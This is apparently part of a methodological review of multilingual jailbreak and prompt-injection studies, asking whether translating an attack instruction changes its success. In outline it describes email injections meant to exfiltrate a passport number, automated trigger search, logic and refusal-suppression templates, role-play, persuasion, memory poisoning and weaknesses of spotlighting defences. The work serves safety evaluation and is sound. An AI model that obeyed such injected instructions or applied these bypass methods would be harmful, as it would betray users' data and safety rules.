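Vo and colleagues state that the injections consistently raised false positives in every language, but in their table, Irish and Swahili instructions did not raise them on GPT-OSS. The baseline is also uncertain, because their text gives 19% for GPT-OSS and 23% for Qwen3, each 3 points lower than in the table. This difference is trivial compared with the effect of English instructions, but it matters for the languages with the weakest effects. With the lower baseline, Irish instructions have a small positive effect on GPT-OSS, and Swahili ones still have none.

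The paper's significance test doesn't establish whether the language of the instruction matters. It shows an effect of language that varies by model, but it covers the inserted query wording, not the instructions. Its degrees of freedom also correspond to three models and eleven languages, more than the paper describes. The evidence for an effect of instruction language is therefore the size of the differences, which are hard to dismiss for English and Russian.

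### Attacks chosen because they work in English

An attack developed in English may work less well when translated, even if the model is just as vulnerable in the other language. This problem affects a test of Google's Gemini 2.0 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

Shi and colleagues had a simulated user ask Gemini to summarise an email containing an instruction meant to make the model send the attacker a passport number from earlier in the conversation. They call such an instruction a *trigger*. They used an automated search to write triggers, test them on Gemini and revise them based on the results, then translated the finished triggers into German, Spanish, French and Chinese.

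Translation lowered the attack success rate of 74% of triggers, especially those that had been most successful in English. Some weak triggers became more effective, and the largest improvement was in Chinese. The search produced fewer than 20 triggers, and Shi and colleagues present the work as a baseline rather than a systematic study.

*Regression to the mean* would produce much of this pattern even if Gemini were no more vulnerable in English. A trigger's success depends partly on its general idea and partly on its particular English wording, and only the idea survives translation. A search that keeps whatever works in English will favour triggers with unusually effective English wording. Their translations get ordinary wording, so they tend to do worse. Triggers that did badly in English often had unusually ineffective wording, so their translations may do better.

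The argument can be made exact in a simple case. Let $X$ be a trigger's ASR in English and $Y$ its ASR in German. Suppose that triggers do equally well in both languages overall, with the same mean $\mu$ and the same spread, and that the two rates have a linear relationship with correlation $\rho$. Then the expected change for a trigger with an English ASR of $x$ is

$$E[Y - X \mid X = x] = -(1-\rho)(x - \mu)$$

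This difference is negative for triggers above the mean and positive for those below it whenever $\rho$ is less than 1. With an invented mean of 50% in both languages and a correlation of 0.6, a trigger that succeeds 90% of the time in English should succeed about 74% of the time in German, and one that succeeds 20% of the time should rise to 32%, even though German is no safer than English overall.

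Random error in measuring ASR can also cause regression to the mean, but it probably contributed little here. Shi and colleagues evaluated triggers on 500 conversations that the search had not used, which keeps the standard error below about 2.3 percentage points. Those conversations protect against triggers that suit only a few users, but not against triggers that suit only English, because each trigger's wording was the same in all of them. The best English trigger in one version of this task also succeeded 99.8% of the time, so its translations had almost no room to improve.

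How much the exact wording mattered is uncertain. In a related calendar task, Shi and colleagues had another model paraphrase the triggers, and this reduced the highest attack success rate only marginally. This doesn't show that wording is unimportant, because the highest rates before and after paraphrasing may come from different triggers, and the average trigger's success rate may have fallen much more.

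Regression to the mean doesn't by itself explain why Chinese helped weak triggers more than other languages did. Gemini may really have been more vulnerable to instructions in Chinese. Or translating a trigger into Chinese may change it more than translating it into German, which would lower $\rho$. In that case, Chinese should also have caused the largest falls among the strongest triggers.

A tester can separate the effect of selection from the effect of language by selecting triggers in each language and translating them into the other. Suppose triggers selected in English lose 20 points when translated into German, while triggers selected equally strictly in German lose 10 points when translated into English. If selection lowers scores by $s$ points after translation in both groups and English has an advantage of $a$ points, then $s + a = 20$ and $s - a = 10$. Selection therefore accounts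 for 15 of the 20 points and language for 5. Shi and colleagues translated in only one direction, so the two effects can't be separated in their results.

The same doubt applies to the 2023 jailbreak experiment by Deng and colleagues, since their template presumably got its votes because it worked well in English. Some of the 22-point fall after translation may therefore have occurred because the template was unusually effective in English. The instruction in the ICML study has a similar history, since it opens with a phrase that was already common in English-language attacks.

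Limited evidence suggests that developing an attack in English does not always make it less effective in other languages. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested whether agents would assist with illicit tasks over several turns in French, Hindi and Telugu. On two recent models, planning the attack in the target language instead of English changed the harm score by at most 2.2 points in either direction. In both cases, the attacks were conversations with messages in the target language, so they were less likely to fail because translation weakened one carefully worded sentence.

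Testing a translated trigger also reveals little about what a determined attacker could do in that language. Chen and colleagues found that injections copied from real websites succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against seven agents. After a program revised the injections in response to each agent's behaviour, the success rates ranged from 31% to 95%. An attacker could do the same in Chinese or Arabic, so a fair test would compare attacks tuned in each language.

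### Defences and newer models

Defences can shrink or widen the differences between languages. Vo and colleagues also tried PromptArmor, a filter in which a model removes suspected injections before the passage is judged. With the filter, Qwen3's false-positive rate for instructions fell from 31–62%, depending on the language, to 28–30%. GPT-OSS's rate ended at 19–25%, still highest for English. A filter built on a multilingual model can evidently recognise instructions in languages as different as Russian and Arabic.

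Other defences may depend on the writing system. Shi and colleagues tested one called *spotlighting*, which inserts a special marker into untrusted text every eight characters and warns the model not to obey the marked text. They found that it works mainly by breaking up words. A single Chinese or Japanese character can carry the meaning of a whole word, so they expect the defence to work poorly in those languages, though they did not test this.

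For the most recent models, the best evidence concerns English instructions in documents written in other languages. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied English instructions meant to plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory, placed in 200 documents across 20 other languages. The stronger of two attacks succeeded in 66.0% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 87.5% to 99.5% on five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results show that a document in another language does not protect a model against an English instruction. Chen and colleagues found that this was also the most common language mismatch on real websites.

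Research on the reverse case, a non-English instruction in an English document, has not kept up with newer models. The injection benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, uses only English and lists cross-lingual robustness as something it does not measure.

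## Which instruction wins when two conflict in different languages?

A chat model often receives instructions from the company that runs the service, the user, and the web pages or documents it opens, all at the same time. The *instruction hierarchy* is a rule for ranking these sources. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), arguing that models often gave text from strangers the same priority as the system prompt. In their version, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text returned by tools. OpenAI later added a level for application developers between the system and the user.

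The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a customer asks the bookshop's assistant to reply in Spanish, it should, because it can do that and still keep the novel's ending secret. If the customer orders it to name the murderer, it should follow the shop's rule against revealing the ending.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write this as a procedure. Start with $\mathcal{B}_0$, the set of all possible responses, and work down the ranking. Let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source $i$. Then

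$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lower-ranked instruction narrows the choice of responses if it fits with everything ranked above it, and otherwise the model ignores it. A faithful translation of an instruction permits the same responses as the original, so translating it changes neither $\mathcal{C}_i$ nor the correct answer. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would therefore resolve a conflict the same way in any pair of languages.

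*IHEval* (2025), a set of nine tasks, showed that mainstream models struggle to recognise which instruction has priority. XIH-Bench extends such tests to conflicts between instructions in different languages.

### How XIH-Bench works

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) present the benchmark in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*. They pair each of six languages (English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese) in the higher-ranked position with each of the six in the lower-ranked position. Of the 36 ordered pairs, six have the same language in both positions and 30 have different ones. They test every pair in three settings: system over user, system over tool, and user over tool.

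The conflicts come from four domains:

| Domain | Higher instruction | Lower instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | Use one format, such as JSON | Use an incompatible format, such as XML |
| Task execution | Translate a passage into Korean | Answer a question about the passage |
| Safety | Announce that access is granted only if the user gives the right code | Make the announcement without the code |
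| Persona | Introduce yourself as one character | Introduce yourself as another |

Each item has a *reference* version, which leaves out the lower instruction, and a *conflict* version, which includes it. With 100 items per combination, three of the domains have 3 × 2 × 36 × 100 = 21,600 instances each. The safety domain has 14,094 because the lower position in its reference version contains only an access code, so there is no second language to vary. The total is 78,894.

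Moon and colleagues ran the benchmark on 13 models from five families, all released by the end of 2025. The models include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three Llama models from 2024.

### What the compliance rate measures

The benchmark's main measure is the Hierarchy Compliance Rate:

$$\text{HCR} = \frac{\text{score with the conflict}}{\text{score without it}}$$

When GPT-5-nano has an English system prompt, a conflicting instruction in a tool's output lowers its score by about the same proportion whether the tool's text is in English or Hindi. With English text, the model scores 95.5% without a conflict and 84.4% with one, a compliance rate of 84.4 / 95.5 = 88.4%. With Hindi text, it scores 73.1% and 64.4%, a compliance rate of 64.4 / 73.1 = 88.1%. Comparing only the scores with a conflict would make Hindi instructions seem much better at diverting the model, because it does worse on the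 Hindi task even without a conflict.

Without this correction, a tester could easily mistake poor performance for disobedience. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models pairs of conflicting text-editing instructions and studied the answers that matched neither. For eight of the models, the most common fault in these answers was choosing the right task but doing it badly.

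Dividing by the baseline can mislead when the baseline is low. With a German user instruction over a French tool instruction, the small Llama-3.2-3B scored 46.9% with the conflict and 49.2% without it, a compliance rate of 95.4%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64.5% and 92.5%, a rate of 69.8%. The small model looks more obedient, although it followed the user's instruction less often. It may have been too weak to follow either instruction reliably. A low baseline also magnifies random error. A change of 5 points in the conflict score moves the rate by 5 points when the baseline is 100%, but by 10 when it is 50%.

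Averages can hide the same problem. With Hindi in the lower position, GPT-5-nano's 18 published rates average about 82.5%, close to the 83.8% for English. Yet the paper's summary table gives 71.0% for Hindi but still 83.8% for English, which makes the model look unusually easy to divert with Hindi instructions. The summary probably averages a separate rate for each domain. A baseline of 73.1% over four domains is about what a model would score if it were almost perfect in three and failed nearly every item in the fourth. The rate for that fourth domain would be close to meaningless, but it would count for a quarter of the average.

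In the safety domain, the two scores measure different things. The reference score is the share of ordinary access attempts that the model handles correctly, including those with the right code. The conflict score is the share of attacks it resists. A model that never grants access to anyone would score low on the first and very high on the second, so its compliance rate could exceed 100%.

Some rates in the results are slightly above 100%. Moon and colleagues treat these as minor side effects of the division, while Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues interpret such values in their own tests as over-defence, in which adding a conflict improves performance on the original task. We can't tell from a single rate which interpretation is right, and chance alone could explain small excesses.

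### English is strong in both positions

These are the average compliance rates for English and Hindi in each position. A high rate in the last two columns means models often set aside a lower instruction in that language.

| Setting | English as higher | Hindi as higher | English as lower | Hindi as lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System over tool | 61.0% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| System over user | 48.6% | 41.8% | 44.3% | 46.3% |
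| User over tool | 60.4% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 62.8% |

English was the hardest language to override in all three settings, and Hindi was among the easiest. When English and Hindi instructions conflicted, models followed the higher-priority instruction an average of 60.9% of the time across the settings if it was in English, but 50.6% if it was in Hindi. So a model's skill in a language can make it more or less likely to follow the hierarchy, depending on which source uses that language.

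Writing the higher-priority instruction in English gave an advantage only when that instruction was in the system prompt. When it came from the user, English ranked fourth of the six languages, behind German, Spanish and Hindi. The advantage also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 71.0% when the higher-priority instruction was in English, more than 11 points above its rate for any other language. GPT-5's rates for all six languages were between 96.1% and 98.4%, which left little room for a difference.

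Some of English's strength may come from awkward wording in the translations. In three of the four domains, Moon and colleagues started with English text, had GPT-5.2 translate it, and then had people review the translations. For the fourth, task execution, they used passages from an existing multilingual collection. English was also the strongest higher language and the hardest to override in that domain, so awkward translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

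The ranking changed in the safety domain. Among six representative models, Hindi was the strongest higher language (54.0%, against 50.2% for English), and Chinese rather than English was the hardest to override. Hindi's lead may be partly due to calculating the rate as a ratio to a baseline. If models wrongly refused more correct codes under Hindi system prompts, the baseline would fall and the rate would rise, even if the models repelled attacks no better.

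Moon and colleagues also found that a model may favour the language its developer emphasises. They call this *implicit authority*, meaning that instructions in that language are effective in the higher position and hard for lower-position instructions to override. In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the compliance rate with Chinese in the higher position was about 5 percentage points above the average for the other languages, a relative difference of 25.2%. In the French company Mistral's Mistral-Small, the average for German, Spanish and French was 17.3% above the average for English, Hindi and Chinese.

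The evidence that these languages are also harder to override is much weaker, because it depends on including Hindi in the comparison. With Chinese as the lower language, Qwen3-30B's rate was 19.9%, against an average of 21.2% for the other five. Without Hindi, that average falls to 19.6%, and Chinese is no longer harder to override than the rest. Excluding Hindi also changes the result for Mistral-Small, where the three European languages become slightly easier to override than English and Chinese. The results support the claim that a favoured language carries extra weight in the higher position, but they don't establish that it is harder to override in the lower one.

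### Conflicts across languages

Models complied with the higher instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. Moon and colleagues call this the *Language Boundary Effect*. It appeared in 12 of the 13 models and averaged 3.0 points, but most of that came from one setting:

| Setting | Same language | Different languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System over tool | 54.98% | 56.29% | +1.31 |
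| System over user | 43.86% | 45.43% | +1.57 |
| User over tool | 55.72% | 61.96% | +6.24 |

When Moon and colleagues averaged both orders of each language pair, all 15 pairs showed a gain, from 2.2 to 4.0 points, so the effect doesn't depend on a few unusual combinations. They suggest that a change of language helps a model distinguish the two sources, though they did not test this directly.

They also compared each item with and without its conflict, using a regression to adjust for the model, setting, domain and language in each position. A conflict lowered scores by 2.37 points less when the two instructions were in different languages (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 2.75). This advantage was 4.08 points in rule-following and 3.13 in task execution, but they detected no effect in the persona domain. They excluded the safety domain because its reference version has only one language,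 but a separate analysis of its conflict scores found an advantage of 1.28 points.

GPT-5 appears to be the exception among the models. Averaged across all three settings, its rates for same-language and mixed-language conflicts differ by less than a point, which could be because its scores are near perfect. But in the system-over-user setting, mixing languages lowered its average rate from 96.2% to 93.4%. In 27 of the 30 mixed pairs, the rate was lower than when both instructions were in the higher instruction's language. In the same setting, mixing languages raised GPT-5-mini's rate by 6.6 points.

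### What carries over to jailbreaks

The nearest thing in XIH-Bench to translating a jailbreak instruction is to keep the system prompt in English and change the language of the user's conflicting instruction. These are the rates of compliance with the English system prompt:

| Language of the user's instruction | Average of 13 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.9% | 97.2% |
| Chinese | 46.7% | 91.0% |
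| Spanish | 47.6% | 92.7% |
| French | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| German | 49.9% | 95.0% |
| Hindi | 52.4% | 95.9% |

On average, a user's instruction was less effective in every other language than in English, by 0.8 to 6.5 points. Translating the jailbreak instruction also made it less successful in the 2023 experiment by Deng and colleagues, but the drop there was much larger. On GPT-5, however, every translated instruction was more effective than the English one. GPT-5 lost 2.8% of its performance to the conflict when the instruction was in English and 9.0% when it was in Chinese. Testing only English instructions would therefore have underestimated the problem on GPT-5, the most compliant model in the study.

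Even in this comparison, the rows of the table may differ in the language of the task as well as that of the user's instruction. The reference scores vary with the language assigned to the lower position, although the reference version has no lower instruction. The most likely reason is that some of the material the model has to process, such as the passage to be translated, is also in that language.

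Most of the conflicts are also harmless. A model that switches from JSON to XML has followed the wrong source, but it hasn't done something it would normally refuse to do. The safety domain is closer to a jailbreak because it tests attempts to get around a rule, but a successful attempt only makes the model print a fixed phrase. The persona domain resembles role-play jailbreaks in form, but the adjusted benefit of mixing languages there was about zero. Neither domain gives much reason to expect that changing the language would protect a model against a role-play template.

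A jailbreak may not involve two conflicting written instructions. Wallace and colleagues point out that jailbreaks target the safety behaviour a model learned in training and often don't contradict anything earlier in the conversation. For OpenAI's models, the hierarchy still applies in principle. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes hard safety rules that neither users nor developers can override. But a rule learned in training isn't written in the prompt, so there may be no visible change of language between the rule and the jailbreak instruction.

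Developers can create a written conflict by putting a safety policy in the system prompt. Guo and colleagues did this in their safety tests and found that training GPT-5-Mini on instruction conflicts reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. When the policy is written, the language of the system prompt is another factor to test. XIH-Bench gives some reason to expect models to follow an English policy more reliably than a Hindi one, but the order is reversed in its safety domain, the most relevant of the four.

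The user-over-tool setting is a closer match for prompt injection. When the user's instruction was in one of the five non-English languages, models resisted an English instruction in the tool's output slightly more often than one in the user's language. The difference ranged from 0.3 points for French to 4.6 for Chinese. English injections in other-language material are the most common mismatch on real web pages, and in this test they had no advantage over injections in the user's language.

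Training a model on instruction conflicts in one language may help it follow the higher-priority instruction in others. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues trained two small models from 2026 on 9,544 English conflicts and tested them on four benchmarks, including three domains of XIH-Bench. Resistance to the lower-priority instruction rose in every category measured. They averaged the XIH-Bench results over all 36 language pairs, so the gaps between languages may not have narrowed.

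## What can tests that translate the whole prompt show?

Most multilingual jailbreak studies translate the whole prompt, so they can't separate the effect of the instruction's language from the effect of the request's language. They can still give indirect evidence about the instruction if they also test the requests without the jailbreak in each language.

### Plain requests as a baseline

In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 5% of plain requests in English and 20% of the same requests in Thai. A jailbreak raises these rates to 60% in English and 50% in Thai. The rate with the jailbreak is only 10 points lower in Thai, but the jailbreak's effect is 25 points smaller, because it added 55 points in English and 30 in Thai.

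That last figure is a *difference of differences*. Write $p_{0E}$ and $p_{0X}$ for the attack success rates (ASRs) of plain requests in English and in language X. Then

$$D = (p_{XX} - p_{0X}) - (p_{EE} - p_{0E})$$

Subtracting the plain rates removes the effect that the request's language has by itself. To see what remains, add and subtract the ASR for an English instruction with a translated request (EX):

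$$D = \underbrace{(p_{XX} - p_{EX})}_{\text{translating the instruction}} + \underbrace{(p_{EX} - p_{0X}) - (p_{EE} - p_{0E})}_{\text{extra effect of an English instruction on requests in X}}$$

Testers want to know the first part. $D$ equals it only if an English instruction adds as much to requests in X as to requests in English, and testers can't check that without EX. In the 2023 data from Deng and colleagues, which include EX, the second part is −0.7 points for ChatGPT but +7.5 for GPT-4, so the assumption of equal effects can be nearly right for one model and far off for another.

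A high baseline can also make $D$ negative. If a model already answers half of the plain requests in Telugu, a jailbreak can add at most 50 points. A rough check is to divide the gain by the largest possible gain. In the invented example, the jailbreak added 55 of a possible 95 points in English (58%) and 30 of a possible 80 in Thai (38%), so Thai's higher baseline doesn't explain the whole difference.

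### Six models in ten languages

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak on six models. Five of the models are from 2024, and the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4, is from 2025. The requests came from two standard collections, HarmBench (200 requests) and AdvBench (520). GPT-4o judged the answers.

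The first attack rewrites the request as a logical formula and presents the task as an exercise in formal semantics. The second is a template that combines refusal suppression with a string of odd text. Its makers had tuned this version to work on GPT-4o.

Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In their ranking across all six models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe under the logic attack. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests and the safest under both attacks.

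The models differ in a way that these rankings don't show. The table uses the HarmBench results, and each cell gives the ASR in English followed by the average for the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu).

| Model | Plain requests | Logic attack | $D$, logic attack | Template | $D$, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% / 5.8% | 61.0% / 59.8% | −3.0 | 15.0% / 52.7% | +35.8 |
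| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% / 3.3% | 6.0% / 14.7% | +11.3 | 0.0% / 25.5% | +28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% / 40.2% | 66.5% / 43.2% | −50.0 | 47.5% / 84.8% | +10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% / 49.7% | 74.0% / 37.5% | −80.2 | 94.5% / 71.2% | −67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% / 30.2% | 59.5% / 38.5% | −49.2 | 99.5% / 80.7% | −47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% / 36.3% | 80.0% / 27.2% | −77.7 | 99.0% / 72.0% | −51.8 |

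The logic attack had a smaller effect in the low-resource languages on every model except Claude. The template had a smaller effect in those languages on the three smallest models and a larger one on the other three. Each of the twelve values of $D$ keeps its sign on AdvBench, so the split isn't specific to one set of requests.

Limited room for an increase explains only some of the negative values. On Llama-3.1-8B, the template produced 94% of the possible increase in unsafe answers in English but 43% in the low-resource languages. In those languages, the logic attack produced fewer unsafe answers than plain requests did, perhaps because the model couldn't interpret the formula. Atil and colleagues report only the share of unsafe answers, so it is unclear whether refusals or invalid responses replaced them.

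The split over the template matches how well the models handle the languages. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama-3.1-70B scored between 59% and 75%, while the three smaller models scored between 35% and 40%. A template may lose its effect in languages the model handles poorly. But the template also succeeded least often in English on the three higher-scoring models, so its success rate had more room to rise in other languages. On Claude, it never succeeded in English but succeeded on 44.0% of requests in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. Six models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

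More fundamentally, the instructions may never have changed language. For the logic attack, Atil and colleagues translated the ordinary words inside the formula. Those words describe the harmful act, so they belong to the request. The paper doesn't mention translating the instruction around the formula or specify the template's language. If both stayed in English, the tests measured EX instead of XX, and $D$ contains only the second part of the formula above. The results would then show only how English instructions work on translated requests.

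Word choice mattered even within one language. When Atil and colleagues replaced words in the English formulas with synonyms, the ASR on HarmBench changed by 1.0 to 31.0 points, depending on the model. Every translation involves many such choices, so some gaps between languages may come from word choice.

### English and Mexican Spanish

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and better translations. The study started with 363 jailbreak scenarios in US English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated the text into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the translation.

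Nine American raters scored the English answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and nine Mexican raters scored the Spanish ones. An attack counted as a success whenever a rater scored the answer above 1, so even a "mildly harmful" answer counted.

| Model | ASR in English | ASR in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
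| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. A developer who compared the two only in English would pick Qwen Omni for Mexican users, even though it is the more vulnerable of the two in Spanish.

Ford and colleagues also compared types of attack using odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio below 1 means an attack succeeded less often in Spanish than in English. Role-play had the lowest ratio, 0.45. At that ratio, an attack that worked half the time in English would work about 31% of the time in Spanish. Response priming, persuasion, refusal suppression and orders to ignore instructions had ratios between 0.53 and 0.61.

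ASR rose instead for attacks that paired a harmful image with a harmless caption, with a ratio of 1.58. Images in general didn't show this rise, since the average ASR for all prompts with images fell from 26.7% to about 22%.

The ratios may only compare each attack's change in Spanish with the change for added noise. The statistical model uses added noise as the reference for the other attack types, and it is the only type missing from the paper's list of attacks that weakened in Spanish. In that case, the ratios show that role-play weakened more than added noise did, but not how much it weakened. The figure for harmful images could have the same limitation, because its reference is text embedded in an image.

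Ford and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training based on English feedback. They think this training makes models sensitive to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks, so the same rhetoric is less effective in Spanish, while images depend less on language. But training on English feedback could equally have the opposite effect. If it taught a model to recognise and refuse role-play attacks in English, Spanish versions should succeed more often.

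The study included no plain requests, so $D$ can't be calculated. The models may have refused these requests more often in Spanish even without the jailbreak instruction. That is less likely given that Zhou and colleagues found several models gave unsafe answers more often to Spanish requests than to English ones, but they didn't test these four models.

The results are also hard to compare because a different group of raters scored each language. Any answer rated above 1 counted as a success, so a small difference in where the groups drew the line between harmless and mildly harmful could change the ASR considerably. Raters agreed with others in their own group about equally often in both languages, but this doesn't show that the two groups drew the line in the same place.

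Ford and colleagues argue that a uniform difference in leniency would have shifted the ratings of every model and attack type in the same direction. Instead, Qwen Omni's ASR and the results for the harmful-image attacks rose while most other results fell. This rules out uniform leniency as the only cause, but raters could still have been more lenient about some kinds of answer than others, such as fiction written in character. Bilingual raters who scored answers in both languages could have settled the question.

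The translators also kept close to the English and didn't adapt the scenarios to Mexican culture. A cover story written for American readers may be less convincing in Mexico, however the model was trained. Ford and colleagues reply that a cultural mismatch would weaken all attacks equally. But a role-play relies more on a persuasive story than a harmful image does, so the mismatch may weaken it more.

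### Persuasion in Indian languages

*IndicSafeEval* (September 2026) used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 300 harmful requests with six kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to authority, and Google Translate to translate them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. The gain from persuasion, compared with plain requests in the same languages, averaged 39.1 points for Qwen3-8B, 31.6 for Gemma3-4B and 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

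Llama gained least from persuasion because it already answered so many plain requests. Its ASR for these was above 60% in Marathi and Punjabi. Persuasion raised it to 71.1% in Marathi and 65.1% in Punjabi, gains of at most about 11 and 5 points. In English, the ASR for plain requests was only 27%, which left room for a far larger gain.

The gap between English and the Indian languages also narrows in the averages. Without persuasion, all three models were more vulnerable in the Indian languages than in English. With persuasion, the average ASR across five models was 66.2% in English, about the same as in Bengali (66.4%) and Marathi (66.5%). Hindi was higher, at 72.3%, and Punjabi lower, at 58.6%. This resembles the overall pattern in Atil and colleagues' results, where jailbreaks raise attack success more in English than in other languages. But here the persuasion runs through the whole request,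 so there is no separate instruction that translation could have weakened.

The paper suggests that attack success rates (ASRs) may be lower in Punjabi and Marathi because models know these languages poorly and give short or incoherent answers. The detailed scores support this only in part. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, had an ASR of 68.3% in Hindi but 26.1% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. The judge classed more than half of its Bengali and Punjabi answers as clear refusals or safe redirections, compared with 15.0% of its Hindi answers. Some of the answers classed this way may have been incoherent, because the five-point scale has no score for incoherent answers.

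Llama-3.1-8B behaved quite differently in Punjabi, where it clearly refused only 3.4% of the prompts. Another 24.6% of its answers gave partial help, which didn't count as success. On prompts about physical harm, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more often in Punjabi (52.2%) than in Hindi (34.8%), the reverse of the expected order.

To test the effect of response language, the researchers added a sentence requiring answers in English to 180 persuasive Punjabi prompts about illegal activity. The attack success rate rose from 68.89% to 82.22%, which amounts to 24 more harmful answers. The rate rose by 20 percentage points for appeals to authority, but by only 3.33 points for logical appeals, which already succeeded 86.67% of the time.

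Because the added sentence was itself in English, the response language and the language of an instruction changed together. Separating the two would take four versions of the sentence, and the researchers tested one:

| | Sentence asks for a Punjabi answer | Sentence asks for an English answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentence in Punjabi** | not tested | not tested |
| **Sentence in English** | not tested | 82.22% |

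If the attack success rate is just as high when a Punjabi sentence asks for an English answer, the response language is the more likely cause. If the attack success rate is high when an English sentence asks for a Punjabi answer, the English instruction itself had an effect.

### Agents over several turns

An attacker who can rephrase a failed prompt depends less on any one translation. In *Helpful to a Fault* (February 2026), an attacking model tried to get agents to carry out 44 illicit tasks, each in four variants. It could try up to ten plans per prompt, with up to ten turns per plan, and revised its messages after every refusal. The plans were in English and the messages were in one of seven languages.

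| Model | English | Lowest of the other six | Highest of the other six | Success in at least one of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.3% | 46.6% (Chinese and Urdu) | 52.8% (Hindi) | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.7% | 60.2% (Chinese) | 68.8% (Urdu) | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 85.2% | 80.1% (Telugu) | 89.2% (French) | 98.9% |

The researchers conclude that language has a limited effect, and that low-resource languages don't consistently help the attacker. They estimated how likely each new plan was to succeed after all earlier ones had failed, and compared each language with English. Five of the 18 comparisons still showed a clear difference, when chance alone would produce about one. Gemini was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and Qwen3-Next was harder in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language.

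The Telugu result probably doesn't reflect better safety. Qwen3-Next often used its tools imperfectly in Telugu, so it carried out much of the harmful task without producing what the attacker needed. A separate score for harmful actions was slightly higher in Telugu (74.1%) than in English (72.6%).

General incompetence probably doesn't explain the small differences overall. On harmless tasks, the same models' scores ranged only from about 70% to 79% across all models and languages.

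The last column of the table may make switching languages look like a more powerful attack than it is, because it counts seven times as many attempts. The researchers don't compare this result with seven rounds in English, which would probably have raised the success rate too.

These results provide little evidence about fixed templates. If a sentence loses its effect in translation, an adaptive attacker replaces it, so a test with such an attacker would hide the loss of effect that a template test is meant to detect.

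### Has the instruction lost its force?

If jailbreak instructions lose force when translated, that would explain why templates worked less well in low-resource languages on small models, and why role-play seems to have worked less well in Spanish. It wouldn't explain why the template worked better in low-resource languages on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-70B, or why Qwen Omni was more vulnerable in Spanish.

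Poor command of the language could explain the small models' results at least as well. It is a weak explanation for GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 has no obvious difficulty with Spanish. The different raters and the cultural fit of the scenarios are more plausible alternative explanations there.

Bad translation could also explain some of the losses. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, human testers got harmful answers 75.82% of the time, compared with 59.84% for automatically translated prompts, and success rates varied between translators working in the same language. Translation doesn't explain the whole gap, since human testers also did better in English. Errors in automatic translation can't explain the Spanish result, because Ford and colleagues used human translators.

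Every apparent loss of force therefore has at least one other explanation, though no single one accounts for them all. Adding EX, the English instruction with translated requests, would rule out several of these explanations with little extra work. Atil and colleagues already had the English template and the translated requests, so they needed no new translation.

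## Why would the instruction's language matter?

Five mechanisms could make a translated jailbreak instruction work better or worse than the English original. The model may understand the instruction less well (*comprehension*). Its developers may have trained it to refuse such instructions mainly in English (*training coverage*). A separate filter may detect jailbreaks better in some languages than in others (*filtering*). A change of language between the system prompt and the instruction may help the model distinguish the two (*source separation*). Or the instruction may cause the model to answer in another language, in which it is more or less careful (*response language*).

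The table shows whether each mechanism should raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR) when a tester translates the instruction but not the request.

| Explanation | English request (XE compared with EE) | Request in X (XX compared with EX) | Where the change should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Lower | Lower | Languages the model knows poorly |
| Training coverage | Higher | Higher | Languages the model knows well but in which it met few jailbreak instructions in training |
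| Filtering | Higher, if the filter works best in English | Higher, on the same condition | Products with a filter, and nowhere else |
| Source separation | Lower, if an English system prompt forbids the answer | Lower, perhaps by less, because the request already differs from the system prompt | Prompts with a written rule to break |
| Response language | Lower, if answers leave English and English answers are more harmful | Lower, on the same condition | Cases where the answer changes language |

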